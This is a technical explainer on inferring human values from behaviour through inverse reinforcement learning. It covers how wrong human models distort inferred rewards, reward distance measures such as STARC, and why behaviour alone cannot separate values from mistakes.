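# Learning human values with imperfect models of human behaviour

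## Learning what people want from what they do

In value learning, an AI system tries to work out what people want from evidence such as what they do, choose or say, instead of a programmer writing it down. The best-studied version is inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Economists had worked on almost the same problem since the 1980s to predict how people would respond to a new tax or price. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields arrived at very similar equations.

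Researchers try to learn what people want from what they do because wants are hard to write down. Chess is an easy case. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position, which captures what the player wants. Few other tasks have goals that are so easy to specify. Van Roy's cautionary example is King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot to exclude food and his daughter.

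To infer what people want from what they do, a system needs an assumption about how wants produce actions, and the assumptions in common use are all partly false. The published theorems appear to conflict on whether the system's conclusions can still be roughly right.

### A longer road home

Suppose a woman drives home from work by a river road that takes thirty minutes, when another road would take twenty. She may like the view, or she may not know about the faster road. Her journeys look the same either way, but a navigation system built to help her should mention the faster road only in the second case.

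A *reward function* is a numerical description of what a person wants. It gives a value $r(s,a)$ to each action $a$ in each situation, or state, $s$. For the driver it might charge one point per minute at the wheel and credit some unknown number of points, $v$, for the view. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, for instance "river road, nine days in ten". Since many actions pay off only later, the theory adds up rewards over time and multiplies each by a *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step it lies in the future. The total that a person can expect is then

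$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2,a_2) + \dots\right].$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that is ten steps away counts for about 3.5 now. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it counts for about 0.01.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward function. To do that it needs a *human model*: the assumed rule by which a person with a given reward function comes to behave as they do. With a human model in hand, the usual method is *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour would have been most probable. If $\theta$ stands for the unknown numbers in the reward function (here just $v$), and $\tilde\pi(a \mid s;\theta)$ is the probability that the human model gives to action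 $a$, the estimate from $n$ observed actions is

$$\tilde\theta = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \tilde\pi(a_t \mid s_t; \theta).$$

This formula can account for the driver not knowing about a short cut only if the human model allows for it. If the model assumes that she knows every road, the only explanation left for her route is that she likes the view. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans give a similar example in an essay on wrong human models. Someone walks to a café that has already closed, and a program that assumes full knowledge concludes that the person wanted a walk. Steinhardt and Evans point out that this kind of error is hard to notice, because nobody observes a reward function directly and can check the answer against it.

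### Two formulas for human choice

The most common human model is the *Boltzmann-rational model*, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(Q(s,a)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q(s,a')/\tau\right)}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the person can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how noisy the choice is. The person almost always takes the best action when $\tau$ is near zero, and picks almost at random when it is very high.

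We can use the formula to estimate how much the driver values the view. The river road takes ten minutes longer, and she values its view at $v$ minutes, so the difference in $Q$ is $v - 10$. If she takes it nine days in ten and the temperature is 5, then $\exp((v-10)/5) = 9$, and the view is worth about 21 minutes of driving to her. Suppose instead that she takes the river road every day because she doesn't know of any other. Raising $v$ always makes those choices more probable, so $v$ has no finite maximum likelihood estimate. We would wrongly infer that she would accept any delay for the view, when she just doesn't know about the other road.

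That is a severe case of *misspecification*, a mismatch between the assumed human model and how people really behave. Getting only the temperature wrong is much milder. As *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, it simply rescales the reward: a person twice as noisy as assumed looks like a person with the same tastes at half strength, and every trade-off between them survives. (In the driving example this requires the program to estimate the cost of a minute too, from her choices among other roads. If a programmer has fixed that cost at 1 in advance, assuming a temperature of 10 instead of 5 moves the estimate of $v$ from 21 to 32.)

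Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) applied the Boltzmann model to real drivers in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They collected twelve weeks of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles, and fitted a reward function over features such as road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. They applied the exponential formula to whole routes. On trips held back for testing, the most likely route under the fitted model shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a rule that drivers take the fastest route. Applying the formula at each junction instead scored 77%.

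The two versions are different models of human behaviour. Suppose there are three equally good routes from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch and then fork. The whole-route version gives each route a probability of one third, while the turn-by-turn version gives 50% to the separate route and 25% to each of the others. So "Boltzmann-rational" leaves some modelling choices open, and each choice can lead us to infer a different reward from the same data.

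For choices between two options, researchers use the *Bradley–Terry model*:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(r(A) - r(B))\right)}.$$

This is the Boltzmann formula with two actions and a temperature of 1. The probabilities depend only on the difference in reward between the actions. If the two are equally good, the person picks each with probability 50%. If the difference is 1, the person picks the better action 73% of the time, and if it is 3, 95% of the time.

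Much of the training of language models uses Bradley–Terry as its human model. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developers fit a reward model, a neural network that scores each answer, to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible under the formula. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Van Roy credits Paul Christiano and colleagues with popularising it in 2017 for comparisons between short stretches of behaviour. In that setting, $r(A)$ is the sum of the rewards along stretch $A$.

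In a short talk, *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan (2023) treats Boltzmann and Bradley–Terry as different names for the same assumption, that people are noisily rational. Dragan says this assumption "can be useful" but is "completely wrong".

### Why not simply copy the person?

A program can also learn the policy directly from examples, without inferring what the person wants. Researchers call this behaviour cloning. It would work well for the commute, because the program could send the driver along the river without a theory of why the driver takes that route.

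If the bridge on a driver's usual route closes, or she moves house, her old policy gives no guidance about roads she has never had to choose between. A reward function that assigns values to travel time and scenery can still rank any route. Ng and Russell described the reward function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) quotes this description in support of inverse reinforcement learning.

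Google's route planner infers travellers' preferences from their trips. Every destination sets a new planning problem, so learning a separate policy for each would be impractical. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) instead describes learning a reward for each road segment from travellers' trips, storing the rewards, and searching for the highest-reward path when someone asks for directions. Compared with manually designed scoring, this increased the share of trips where the planner picked exactly the traveller's route by 15.9% for cars and 24.1% for two-wheelers. It still matched only about half of car trips exactly.

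However, a learned reward function can fail to transfer to new settings. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car whose reward function is learned from city driving. If that reward function mixes what drivers want with how city traffic behaves, the car may drive well in the city but badly in the country.

The other reason for inferring what people want is to do better than they did. Christiano argues that the usual maxim, that more accurate models are better, fails here, because a perfectly accurate model of someone's behaviour only lets a system imitate them perfectly. Any improvement has to come from the part of the human model that separates mistakes from preferences. A navigation system can offer the driver her short cut only if it classifies the river road as a mistake. On this view the model of human error is "the main affair", and a fault in it undermines the improvement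 over copying that value learning was supposed to provide.

### Why the human model is always wrong

The Boltzmann model allows only for random mistakes, and the more reward a mistake would lose, the rarer it is. Given enough data, random mistakes mostly average out. But the errors that psychologists have documented consistently go in a particular direction, so more data from the same person just repeats them. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) single out three such errors in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

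One is *myopia*, the overvaluing of rewards that come soon. In the formulas above, the person plans with a smaller $\gamma$ than the observer assumes. Steinhardt and Evans simulated how this affects inference about Alice, who has nine days to write a tedious paper and leaves it to the last possible day. After six days of delay, a program that modelled Alice as rational apart from random slips inferred with near certainty that the paper did not matter to her. A program that allowed for steep discounting of short delays never reached that conclusion.

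People also have an *illusion of control*, which means they overestimate their influence over chance events. Hong and colleagues represent this by raising the true probability of each outcome to a power $n$ and rescaling, so that the most likely outcome seems closer to certain as $n$ grows. For example, with $n = 3$, a driver with a 70% chance of getting over a snowy pass feels that her chance is 93%. An observer who knows the real odds and assumes the driver does too will conclude that she doesn't much mind getting stuck.

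The third bias is *misjudged physics*. Experiments on projectile motion in 1981 found that people underestimate the effect of inertia on moving objects. Someone with this misconception who steers a drifting craft will miss the target, and an observer who assumes the person understands the physics may conclude that they were aiming for the place where the craft ended up.

A researcher can build any of these biases into the human model, which should help, but the list of known biases is long and nobody thinks it is complete. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, doubt that anyone will ever have a human model entirely free of misspecification, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work so far on inferring the rewards of people who reason imperfectly.

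The observer can also lack information that the person had. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes medical data that omit something the clinician could see at the time. A sensible treatment then looks like an error, and the inferred reward may be misleading.

A wrong human model does not always fit behaviour badly. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) considers people with limited attention in a task with ice patches, traffic cones and parked cars. A model that assumes unlimited attention might still account for what they do if it is given a suitable reward function. The reward function the researchers tried included a bonus for visiting ice.

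### The question about K

A model that predicts someone's behaviour with only small errors can still be badly wrong about what they want. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who does a boring job for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person loves boring work will predict 99% of the days correctly but be quite wrong about what the person cares about.

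One example doesn't establish how often this happens, or whether some reasonable condition would rule it out. So the useful question is a quantitative one. Write $\theta^*$ for the person's true reward and $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred one, $\pi^*$ for the way the person really turns rewards into behaviour and $\tilde\pi$ for the assumed human model. Is there a constant $K$ such that

$$\text{distance}(\theta^*, \tilde\theta) \;\le\; K \times \text{distance}(\pi^*, \tilde\pi),$$

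and under what conditions?

A guarantee needs a single $K$, fixed in advance, that holds for every person and human model meeting the conditions, because some $K$ will fit almost any single case after the fact. $K$ also has to be reasonably small, since a $K$ of a million would guarantee nothing useful when the human model is off by one part in a hundred. The inequality gives only an upper bound on the reward error, so halving the model error halves the bound but not necessarily the reward error itself.

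Hong and colleagues argue that if small errors in the human model can produce catastrophic errors in the inferred reward, then "the entire framework of reward learning seems ill-fated", because nobody will ever have a perfect model of human behaviour. If the reward is instead sure to become more accurate as the human model does, the difficulty of modelling people is no reason to despair, since each improvement brings AI systems closer to what people want. They prove that small, adversarially placed biases can ruin the inferred reward, but also that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model when the human model satisfies a curvature condition. Earlier impossibility results raise a separate worry, that no amount of observed behaviour is enough on its own to distinguish a person's values from their mistakes.

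## How errors in a reward and in a human model are measured

The inequality that defines $K$ has a distance on each side, and it is meaningful only once we define both distances. Two reward functions can be almost identical by one measure and as different as possible by another. So a claim that the inferred reward will be "close" to the true one, or that a human model is "nearly right", must specify the measure.

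### How wrong is the human model?

A human model gives each action a probability, so we can compare it with a real person by measuring the distance between two probability distributions. Hong and colleagues use *KL divergence*. In a single state $s$, for a person with reward parameters $\theta$, it is

$$D(s,\theta) = \sum_a \pi^*(a \mid s;\theta)\, \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s;\theta)}{\tilde\pi(a \mid s;\theta)}.$$

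The KL divergence is zero when the model gives every action its true probability. For the driver who chooses the river road nine days in ten, a model that puts the figure at 80% has a divergence of 0.037, and one that puts it at 50% has a divergence of 0.37. A model that gives the other, faster road zero probability has an infinite divergence, because she sometimes takes it. KL divergence isn't symmetric, and Hong and colleagues put the person's distribution first so that the average is over the actions people actually take, which are also the source of the data.

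There are two ways to turn these values into one number for the whole model:

$$d_{\text{worst}} = \sup_{\theta}\,\sup_{s}\, D(s,\theta), \qquad\qquad d_{\text{weighted}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w^*}\left[D(s,\theta^*)\right].$$

The worst-case divergence is the largest value over every state and every reward a person might have. The weighted divergence is an average over the states a particular person visits, given the reward she really has. The weight $w^*$ is how often she visits each state, with later visits discounted. Suppose the divergence is 0.01 at the junctions on a driver's commute and 2 at the airport exit, which accounts for one in 500 of her decisions. The weighted divergence is 0.014. The worst-case divergence is at least 2 and may be much higher, because it also covers how she would drive if she wanted different things.

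The weighted divergence is an average and the worst-case divergence is a maximum, so the weighted divergence is never larger. A negative theorem shows that a small model error can accompany a large reward error. It is stronger when it uses the worst-case divergence, because the inference then fails even though the model is nearly right everywhere and for every possible reward. A positive theorem uses the model error to set an upper bound on the reward error, so it is better stated with the weighted divergence, which can make the bound tighter. The model can then be very wrong at the airport exit without raising the bound much.

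Hong and colleagues use the more demanding measure in each of their two theorems. The theorems would contradict each other if they covered the same human models and data, so they must differ in some other assumption.

A human model can predict behaviour well and still have a large error in this sense. Suppose the driver who knows only the river road cares nothing for the view. A Boltzmann model with a very high $v$ fits all her trips. But the weighted divergence compares her with the model at her true reward, where $v = 0$. With a temperature of 5, the model then gives the river road a probability of only 12%, and the divergence is 2.1. Her ignorance therefore counts as a large model error. This makes the measure awkward to use, because nobody can compute it for a real person without already knowing what that person wants.

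### The trouble with comparing parameters

Hong and colleagues measure error in the reward by the squared distance between parameters, $\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|_2^2$. They chose this measure because inferred rewards are meant to be used in new environments, and for any small disagreement between two rewards, some environment magnifies it. Without knowing where the reward will be used, they can't bound the loss in performance, so they bound the error in the reward itself.

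Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that this distance can be large between rewards that rank all policies the same way and small between rewards that rank them in opposite orders. Let $R$ be a reward that subtracts 1 point per minute of driving and adds 5 points for the view. Multiplying $R$ by 100 moves the parameters from $(1, 5)$ to $(100, 500)$, a distance of about 505, but leaves every comparison between routes unchanged. The distance between $0.001R$ and $-0.001R$ is only about 0.01, yet $-0.001R$ rewards time spent in traffic and penalises the view, so it ranks all policies in the opposite order.

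A small parameter distance can still guarantee a small loss. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) includes a lemma for rewards that are weighted sums of features. If the absolute errors in the weights add up to at most $\epsilon$, then choosing by the learned weights loses at most $2\epsilon$ of true utility. By that standard, confusing $0.001R$ with $-0.001R$ is harmless, because with such a tiny reward there is almost nothing to lose. But the scale of a reward function is arbitrary, and 0.005 points may be everything that was at stake in the choice of road. The paper therefore divides the loss by the gap in utility between the best and worst available choices, which gives the share of the possible value that is lost.

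*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) considers two ways to test an inferred reward without computing a distance between rewards. One is to check it against held-out data, but this only establishes accuracy on situations like those in the data, and a system that optimises the reward will move into other situations. The other is to optimise the inferred reward and score the resulting policy by the true one. This takes a lot of computation, a poor score could come from faults in either the reward or the optimiser, and the method is no use for proving theorems.

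### Building a better distance

Skalse and colleagues instead remove every difference between two rewards that can't affect how the rewards rank policies, then measure what remains. They call this measure the *STARC distance*, short for "standardised reward comparison". It requires rewards that can also depend on the next state $s'$, written $R(s,a,s')$.

One difference to remove is *potential shaping*. Pick any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, and give every move from a state $s$ to a state $s'$ an extra reward of

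$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Suppose the driver can go straight home or stop at a viewpoint on the way, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Set $\Phi$ to 100 at the viewpoint and 0 elsewhere. Shaping then adds 90 points for driving to the viewpoint and subtracts 100 for leaving it. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to $0.9 \times 100 = 90$ from the start, and the two changes cancel. In general, potential shaping changes the total from a given starting state by the same amount for every policy, so it can't alter their ranking.

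The other is *redistribution over next states*. If an action can lead to several states, only its expected reward affects the driver's choice. Suppose the driver has a 70% chance of getting over a snowy pass, and values getting over at 10 and getting stuck at −20. The expected reward is $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times (-20) = 1$. Values of −2 for getting over and 8 for getting stuck also give 1, so a driver who prefers getting stuck would make the same choices.

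Skalse and Abate rely on an exact result here: two rewards rank all policies alike, in a given environment, if and only if they differ by potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. The STARC distance removes all of these in turn:

1. Among all the rewards that differ from $R$ only by potential shaping and redistribution, take the smallest, meaning the one with the least sum of squares. Call it $c(R)$.
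2. Divide $c(R)$ by its length, which removes the scale. (If $c(R)$ is zero, leave it alone.)
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results:

$$d(R_1,R_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left\| \frac{c(R_1)}{\|c(R_1)\|_2} - \frac{c(R_2)}{\|c(R_2)\|_2} \right\|_2.$$

Suppose the driver chooses each day between the fast road (20 minutes), the river road (30 minutes, with a view) and a road through town (30 minutes, no view), and the choice affects nothing else. The view is worth 5 points to her, so the true rewards are −20, −25 and −30. A program with a poor human model overestimates the view's worth as 20 points, and infers rewards of −20, −10 and −30. With only one state, potential shaping can only add the same constant to all three rewards, so step 1 subtracts their average. That gives $(5, 0, -5)$ for the true reward and $(0, 10, -10)$ for the inferred one. Step 2 rescales these to $(0.71,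 0, -0.71)$ and $(0, 0.71, -0.71)$. These vectors are 1 apart, so the STARC distance is 0.5.

### What the number means

The case for this distance rests on its link to *regret*, the true value we lose by optimising the inferred reward. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected total of policy $\pi$ under the true reward $R_1$, and $J_2(\pi)$ for its total under the inferred reward $R_2$. Skalse and colleagues prove that there is a constant $U$ such that, whenever $R_2$ rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$,

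$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; U \cdot \left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right) \cdot d(R_1,R_2).$$

Switching from one policy to another that looks no worse under the inferred reward can lower the true expected return by at most $U \cdot d$ times the gap between the best and worst policies' true returns, where $d$ is the STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards and $U$ is a constant. For some such pair of policies, the loss is at least $L \cdot d$ times that gap, for another constant $L > 0$. A small STARC distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret.

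In the three-road example, the program would send the driver along the river and lose 5 points out of 10. The worst switch it could approve is from the fast road to a coin toss between the river and the town. Both score −20 under the inferred reward, but the switch loses 7.5 points out of 10 under the true reward. The constant $U$ matters because this share is larger than the STARC distance of 0.5. A distance of 0.1 therefore doesn't mean that we lose at most 10%.

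A distance of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies alike, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. The distance equals $\sin(\alpha/2)$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two standardised rewards, so 0.5 corresponds to 60 degrees. An inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 from the true reward is a bad one, and 0.5 is also the distance between any meaningful reward and one that ranks all policies equally. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the value for rewards that are nearly at right angles, which is a little imprecise, since the formula gives 0.71 for a right angle.

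Any other distance that gives both upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret must agree with STARC up to constant factors, so Skalse and Abate regard STARC as the right way to compare rewards. I would add the condition that worst-case regret is what we care about. They acknowledge that STARC is a strong standard and that weaker guarantees might hold under other standards.

The choice of distance between rewards can by itself determine whether a small error can be guaranteed. EPIC, an earlier distance that Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020, ignores potential shaping and scale but not redistribution. Starting from any reward, redistribution alone can produce two rewards whose EPIC distance is almost 1. Boltzmann-rational people with those two rewards behave identically, so even a perfect human model and unlimited data can't guarantee a small error under EPIC.

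### What behaviour can pin down

A reward is *identifiable* if the data could in principle single it out, but strictly speaking, rewards almost never are. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the full policy of a Boltzmann-rational person determines the reward only up to potential shaping and redistribution. This ambiguity doesn't matter in the environment where we observed the person, because all the remaining candidates rank policies the same way and have a STARC distance of zero from each other.

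A perfectly rational person reveals less about her preferences than someone who sometimes makes mistakes. If the driver takes the fast road every day, we learn that it's her favourite but not which road she would put second. We can learn that from occasional mistakes, since under the Boltzmann model she makes worse mistakes less often.

Ambiguity is a bigger problem when error is measured by parameter distance. If two sets of parameters explain the data equally well, no theorem can guarantee that the inferred parameters will be close to the true ones. Hong and colleagues deal with this by assuming that a unique best-fitting parameter exists. They call the assumption "rather strong" and make it because they see identifiability as a separate question from misspecification.

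### When the environment changes

An ambiguity that is harmless in one setting can become harmful when we use the reward in another. Suppose a snowplough raises the driver's chance of getting over the pass from 70% to 90%. If she values getting over at 10 and getting stuck at −20, crossing is now worth 7. Under the alternative values of −2 and 8, it's worth −1. The two rewards were indistinguishable before the plough came, but they now imply opposite decisions about whether to cross.

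Changing the discount factor has a similar effect. In the viewpoint example, the extra 90 points and the later penalty of 100 cancelled because $\gamma$ was 0.9. If we plan with $\gamma = 0.95$ instead, the penalty counts as 95 and the stop loses 5 points. Had we set $\Phi$ to 10,000 there, it would lose 500. So even a tiny change in $\gamma$ can outweigh what the driver cares about.

Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, the rewards that fit the old behaviour include pairs whose STARC distance reaches 1 in the new environment. The same holds for any change in the discount factor, as long as actions affect what happens next. Both results hold even when the human model is exactly right.

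These proofs show that bad candidates exist, not that a program would choose them. A program that knew few people enjoy being stuck in snow could discard the implausible reward. More generally, we can restrict which rewards the program considers. If rewards depend only on the state and action, for example, no two differ by redistribution alone. Even then, potential shaping leaves some ambiguity, and a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it.

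We can also watch the person in more than one environment. Let $a$ be the value of getting over and $b$ the value of getting stuck. We can infer from the driver's choices that $0.7a + 0.3b = 1$ at 70% odds and $0.9a + 0.1b = 7$ at 90% odds. Only $a = 10$ and $b = -20$ satisfy both equations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that earlier work found two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities can be enough to resolve the ambiguity.

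The paper's own experiments used simulated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The researchers learned a reward from 100 demonstrations and measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments. When the demonstrations all came from one environment, the loss was 0.182. Cycling through ten diverse environments cut it to 0.032, and choosing the most informative ones cut it to 0.029, so nearly all of the gain came from variety. Choosing the most informative environments helped more when some of the ten were much more distinctive than others. The loss was then 0.244 with one environment, 0.196 with cycling and 0.126 with choosing. If a new environment depends on aspects of the reward that none of the old ones revealed, some error remains however many demonstrations we collect.

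### What a guarantee has to state

Before we can compare two theorems about misspecified human models, we need to know the following about each:

- How it measures error in the human model, including which states and rewards the measure covers.
- How it measures error in the reward. This can change even a routine result. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), turning a series of guesses about someone's reward into one final guess costs nothing under most distances, because we can average the guesses. Under a distance based on best responses, the error bound for a deterministic method grows by a factor equal to the number of actions.
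- Which reward functions it allows, and whether the true one is sure to be among them.
- Where we may use the inferred reward: only in the environment where we observed the person, or also under other transition probabilities and discount factors.
- Whether it holds on average or in the worst case, and over what. Hong and colleagues' positive result is an average over possible datasets. Skalse and Abate's definition of robustness covers every allowed reward, so a single bad pair is enough to break it. They point out that we can soften this by allowing only a set of likely rewards, in which case the guarantee holds with the probability that the true reward is in the set.

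## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

If every assumed human model is partly wrong, an observer might try to learn the human model from behaviour along with the reward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that behaviour alone can't determine both, however much of it the observer sees.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner is the most general form of human model and covers everything between wanting and acting, including false beliefs, habits and slips. If the person follows the policy $\pi$, any pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R) = \pi$ is a possible explanation of what she does. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume that the observer knows the whole policy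 and can already predict what she will do in every situation.

Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R) = \pi$. To prove it, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ for every reward, including $R$. So behaviour on its own can't rule out any reward.

Banning planners that ignore the reward doesn't help, because a planner that returns $\pi$ for the reward $R$, and acts perfectly rationally for every other reward, fits the behaviour just as well.

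Observing behaviour in more environments doesn't help either. We could work out what the driver wanted by watching her before and after the snowplough came, but only because we knew how she planned. If the planner is unknown, a new environment only extends the policy to more situations, and the same proof applies to the extended policy.

### Five explanations of one driver

Suppose the driver chooses between the river road (30 minutes) and the fast road (20 minutes) in two states, daylight and darkness, and always takes the river road. A sensible explanation is that the view is worth 15 minutes to her by day and nothing after dark, when she takes the river road out of habit. Her evening route is then a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate explanations that fit any behaviour equally well, and show how to turn any explanation into its opposite. For the driver, this gives:

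| Explanation | Reward by day (river, fast) | Reward after dark (river, fast) | Planner | Best roads under this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | −15, −20 | −30, −20 | Finds the best road for daylight and takes it at all hours | River by day, fast after dark |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Takes the river road whatever the reward | Any |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | River always |
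| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Fast always |
| Habit reversed | 15, 20 | 30, 20 | Finds the worst road for daylight and takes it at all hours | Fast by day, river after dark |

All five explanations predict that she takes the river road every time, so more evenings of data wouldn't favour one over another. But they lead to different advice. A navigation system that accepts the habit explanation will suggest the fast road after dark, which would help her. If it accepts the greedy explanation, it will leave her alone, because under that explanation she never makes a mistake. If it accepts the reversed explanation, it will send her the wrong way by day and after dark.

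Any explanation of behaviour as a planner $p$ pursuing a reward $R$ can be reversed. Define the planner $-p$ by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then $(-p)(-R) = p(R)$, so someone who wants the opposite and pursues it backwards behaves identically.

Opposite rewards can fit the same action even when both planners are sensible. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong poker hand and her opponent, Bob, is betting with great confidence. She calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him by flattering his ego, and believe, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. The two rewards are exact opposites for that hand. We could probably tell which is right by watching Alice on other occasions, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this would require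 a great many assumptions about people.

### How much a cautious system can lose

If any reward might be the true one, there is a limit to how much a system can reduce the possible damage by acting cautiously. Whatever policy it follows, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved this for robots with unreliable reward signals in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), and Armstrong and Mindermann apply the theorem to unknown planners.

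The proof pairs each reward with its reverse. Let $M$ and $m$ be the best and worst possible totals under $R$, and let $V$ be the system's total. Its regret is $M - V$. Under $-R$, the best possible total is $-m$ and the system gets $-V$, so its regret is $V - m$. The two regrets add up to a fixed amount:

$$(M - V) + (V - m) = M - m.$$

So at least one of them is $(M - m)/2$ or more. Choosing the $R$ with the largest $M - m$ proves the theorem.

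Under the habit reward, one trip by day and one after dark total −35 at best and −50 at worst. A system that takes the fast road both times gets −40, so it falls short of the best total by 5 points if the habit reward is right and by 10 if its reverse is right. Tossing a coin before each trip gives −42.5 on average and loses 7.5 either way, which is half the 15-point gap between the best and worst totals. No policy can lose less than 7.5 under both rewards.

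This bound concerns the worst case and doesn't depend on how plausible each reward is. Anyone who thinks the driver is more likely to enjoy the view than to hate it can expect to lose less. Everitt and colleagues say their theorem is "not surprising", since a reward signal that may be corrupt in any way has no connection to the true reward. Behaviour likewise has no connection to the true reward if any planner is possible.

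### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work for separating values from mistakes. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, called its *Kolmogorov complexity*.

No explanation can be much simpler than the policy, because a program that produces $p$ and $R$ can produce the policy in one more step, by applying $p$ to $R$. The degenerate explanations are only slightly more complex than the policy. The greedy one, for example, adds a rule that gives 1 point for whatever the policy does and a loop that finds the highest reward. So all three are within some small constant $c$ of the simplest explanation. Reversing an explanation adds little more than two minus signs, so a reward and its opposite are also about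 equally simple.

This puts the degenerate explanations near the minimum, but the sensible explanation might be there too. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it isn't, because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation of their behaviour would have to specify how large this effect is for each person, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to settle questions that people disagree about. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky found that people gave different answers about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

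The conjecture is the weakest part of the case. A complicated explanation can be the shortest way to produce a complicated policy. If the driver's brain weighs time against scenery and then falls back on habit, the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour may do the same. The degenerate explanations, which contain the whole policy, would then be slightly longer. Even a small difference could matter, because the standard way of favouring simplicity halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of length, so twenty extra bits make it about a million times less likely. However, nobody has found a short procedure for inferring people's biases from their behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann count this as evidence that none exists.

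The argument also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the program "0" produces the sensible explanation and every other explanation takes millions of characters. Switching between two languages changes the length of an explanation's shortest program by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as we like. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their result to languages that need little code for basic steps, such as applying a planner to a reward, finding a maximum and reversing a sign. Ordinary programming languages qualify, though what makes a language "reasonable" in general is an open problem. Designing a language that favours the sensible explanation wouldn't help in practice, because the designer would already have to know that explanation.

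Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Penalising running time does not rule out the greedy explanation. That explanation is slow if it runs the policy once for every possible action, but a planner with access to the reward function's code can avoid the repetition. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, also fails because each degenerate explanation has one trivial half.

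### Good predictions and wrong values

Researchers usually judge a model of human behaviour by how well it predicts. Steinhardt explains in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* why a model can predict well and still be wrong about hidden quantities such as tastes. Suppose an economist infers people's tastes in drinks from what they buy. People want cold drinks on warm days, but the data don't include the temperature. The fitted model may attribute the effect of temperature to something else that happened to vary with it, or it may make people's tastes look weaker than they are, so that chance can account for the variation. Either way, the model may predict purchases well, and more data of the same kind won't correct the error.

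Steinhardt proposes requiring models to predict well across many situations, including hypothetical ones. This would expose a model that credited the wrong factor, because its predictions would fail once that factor and the temperature stopped changing together.

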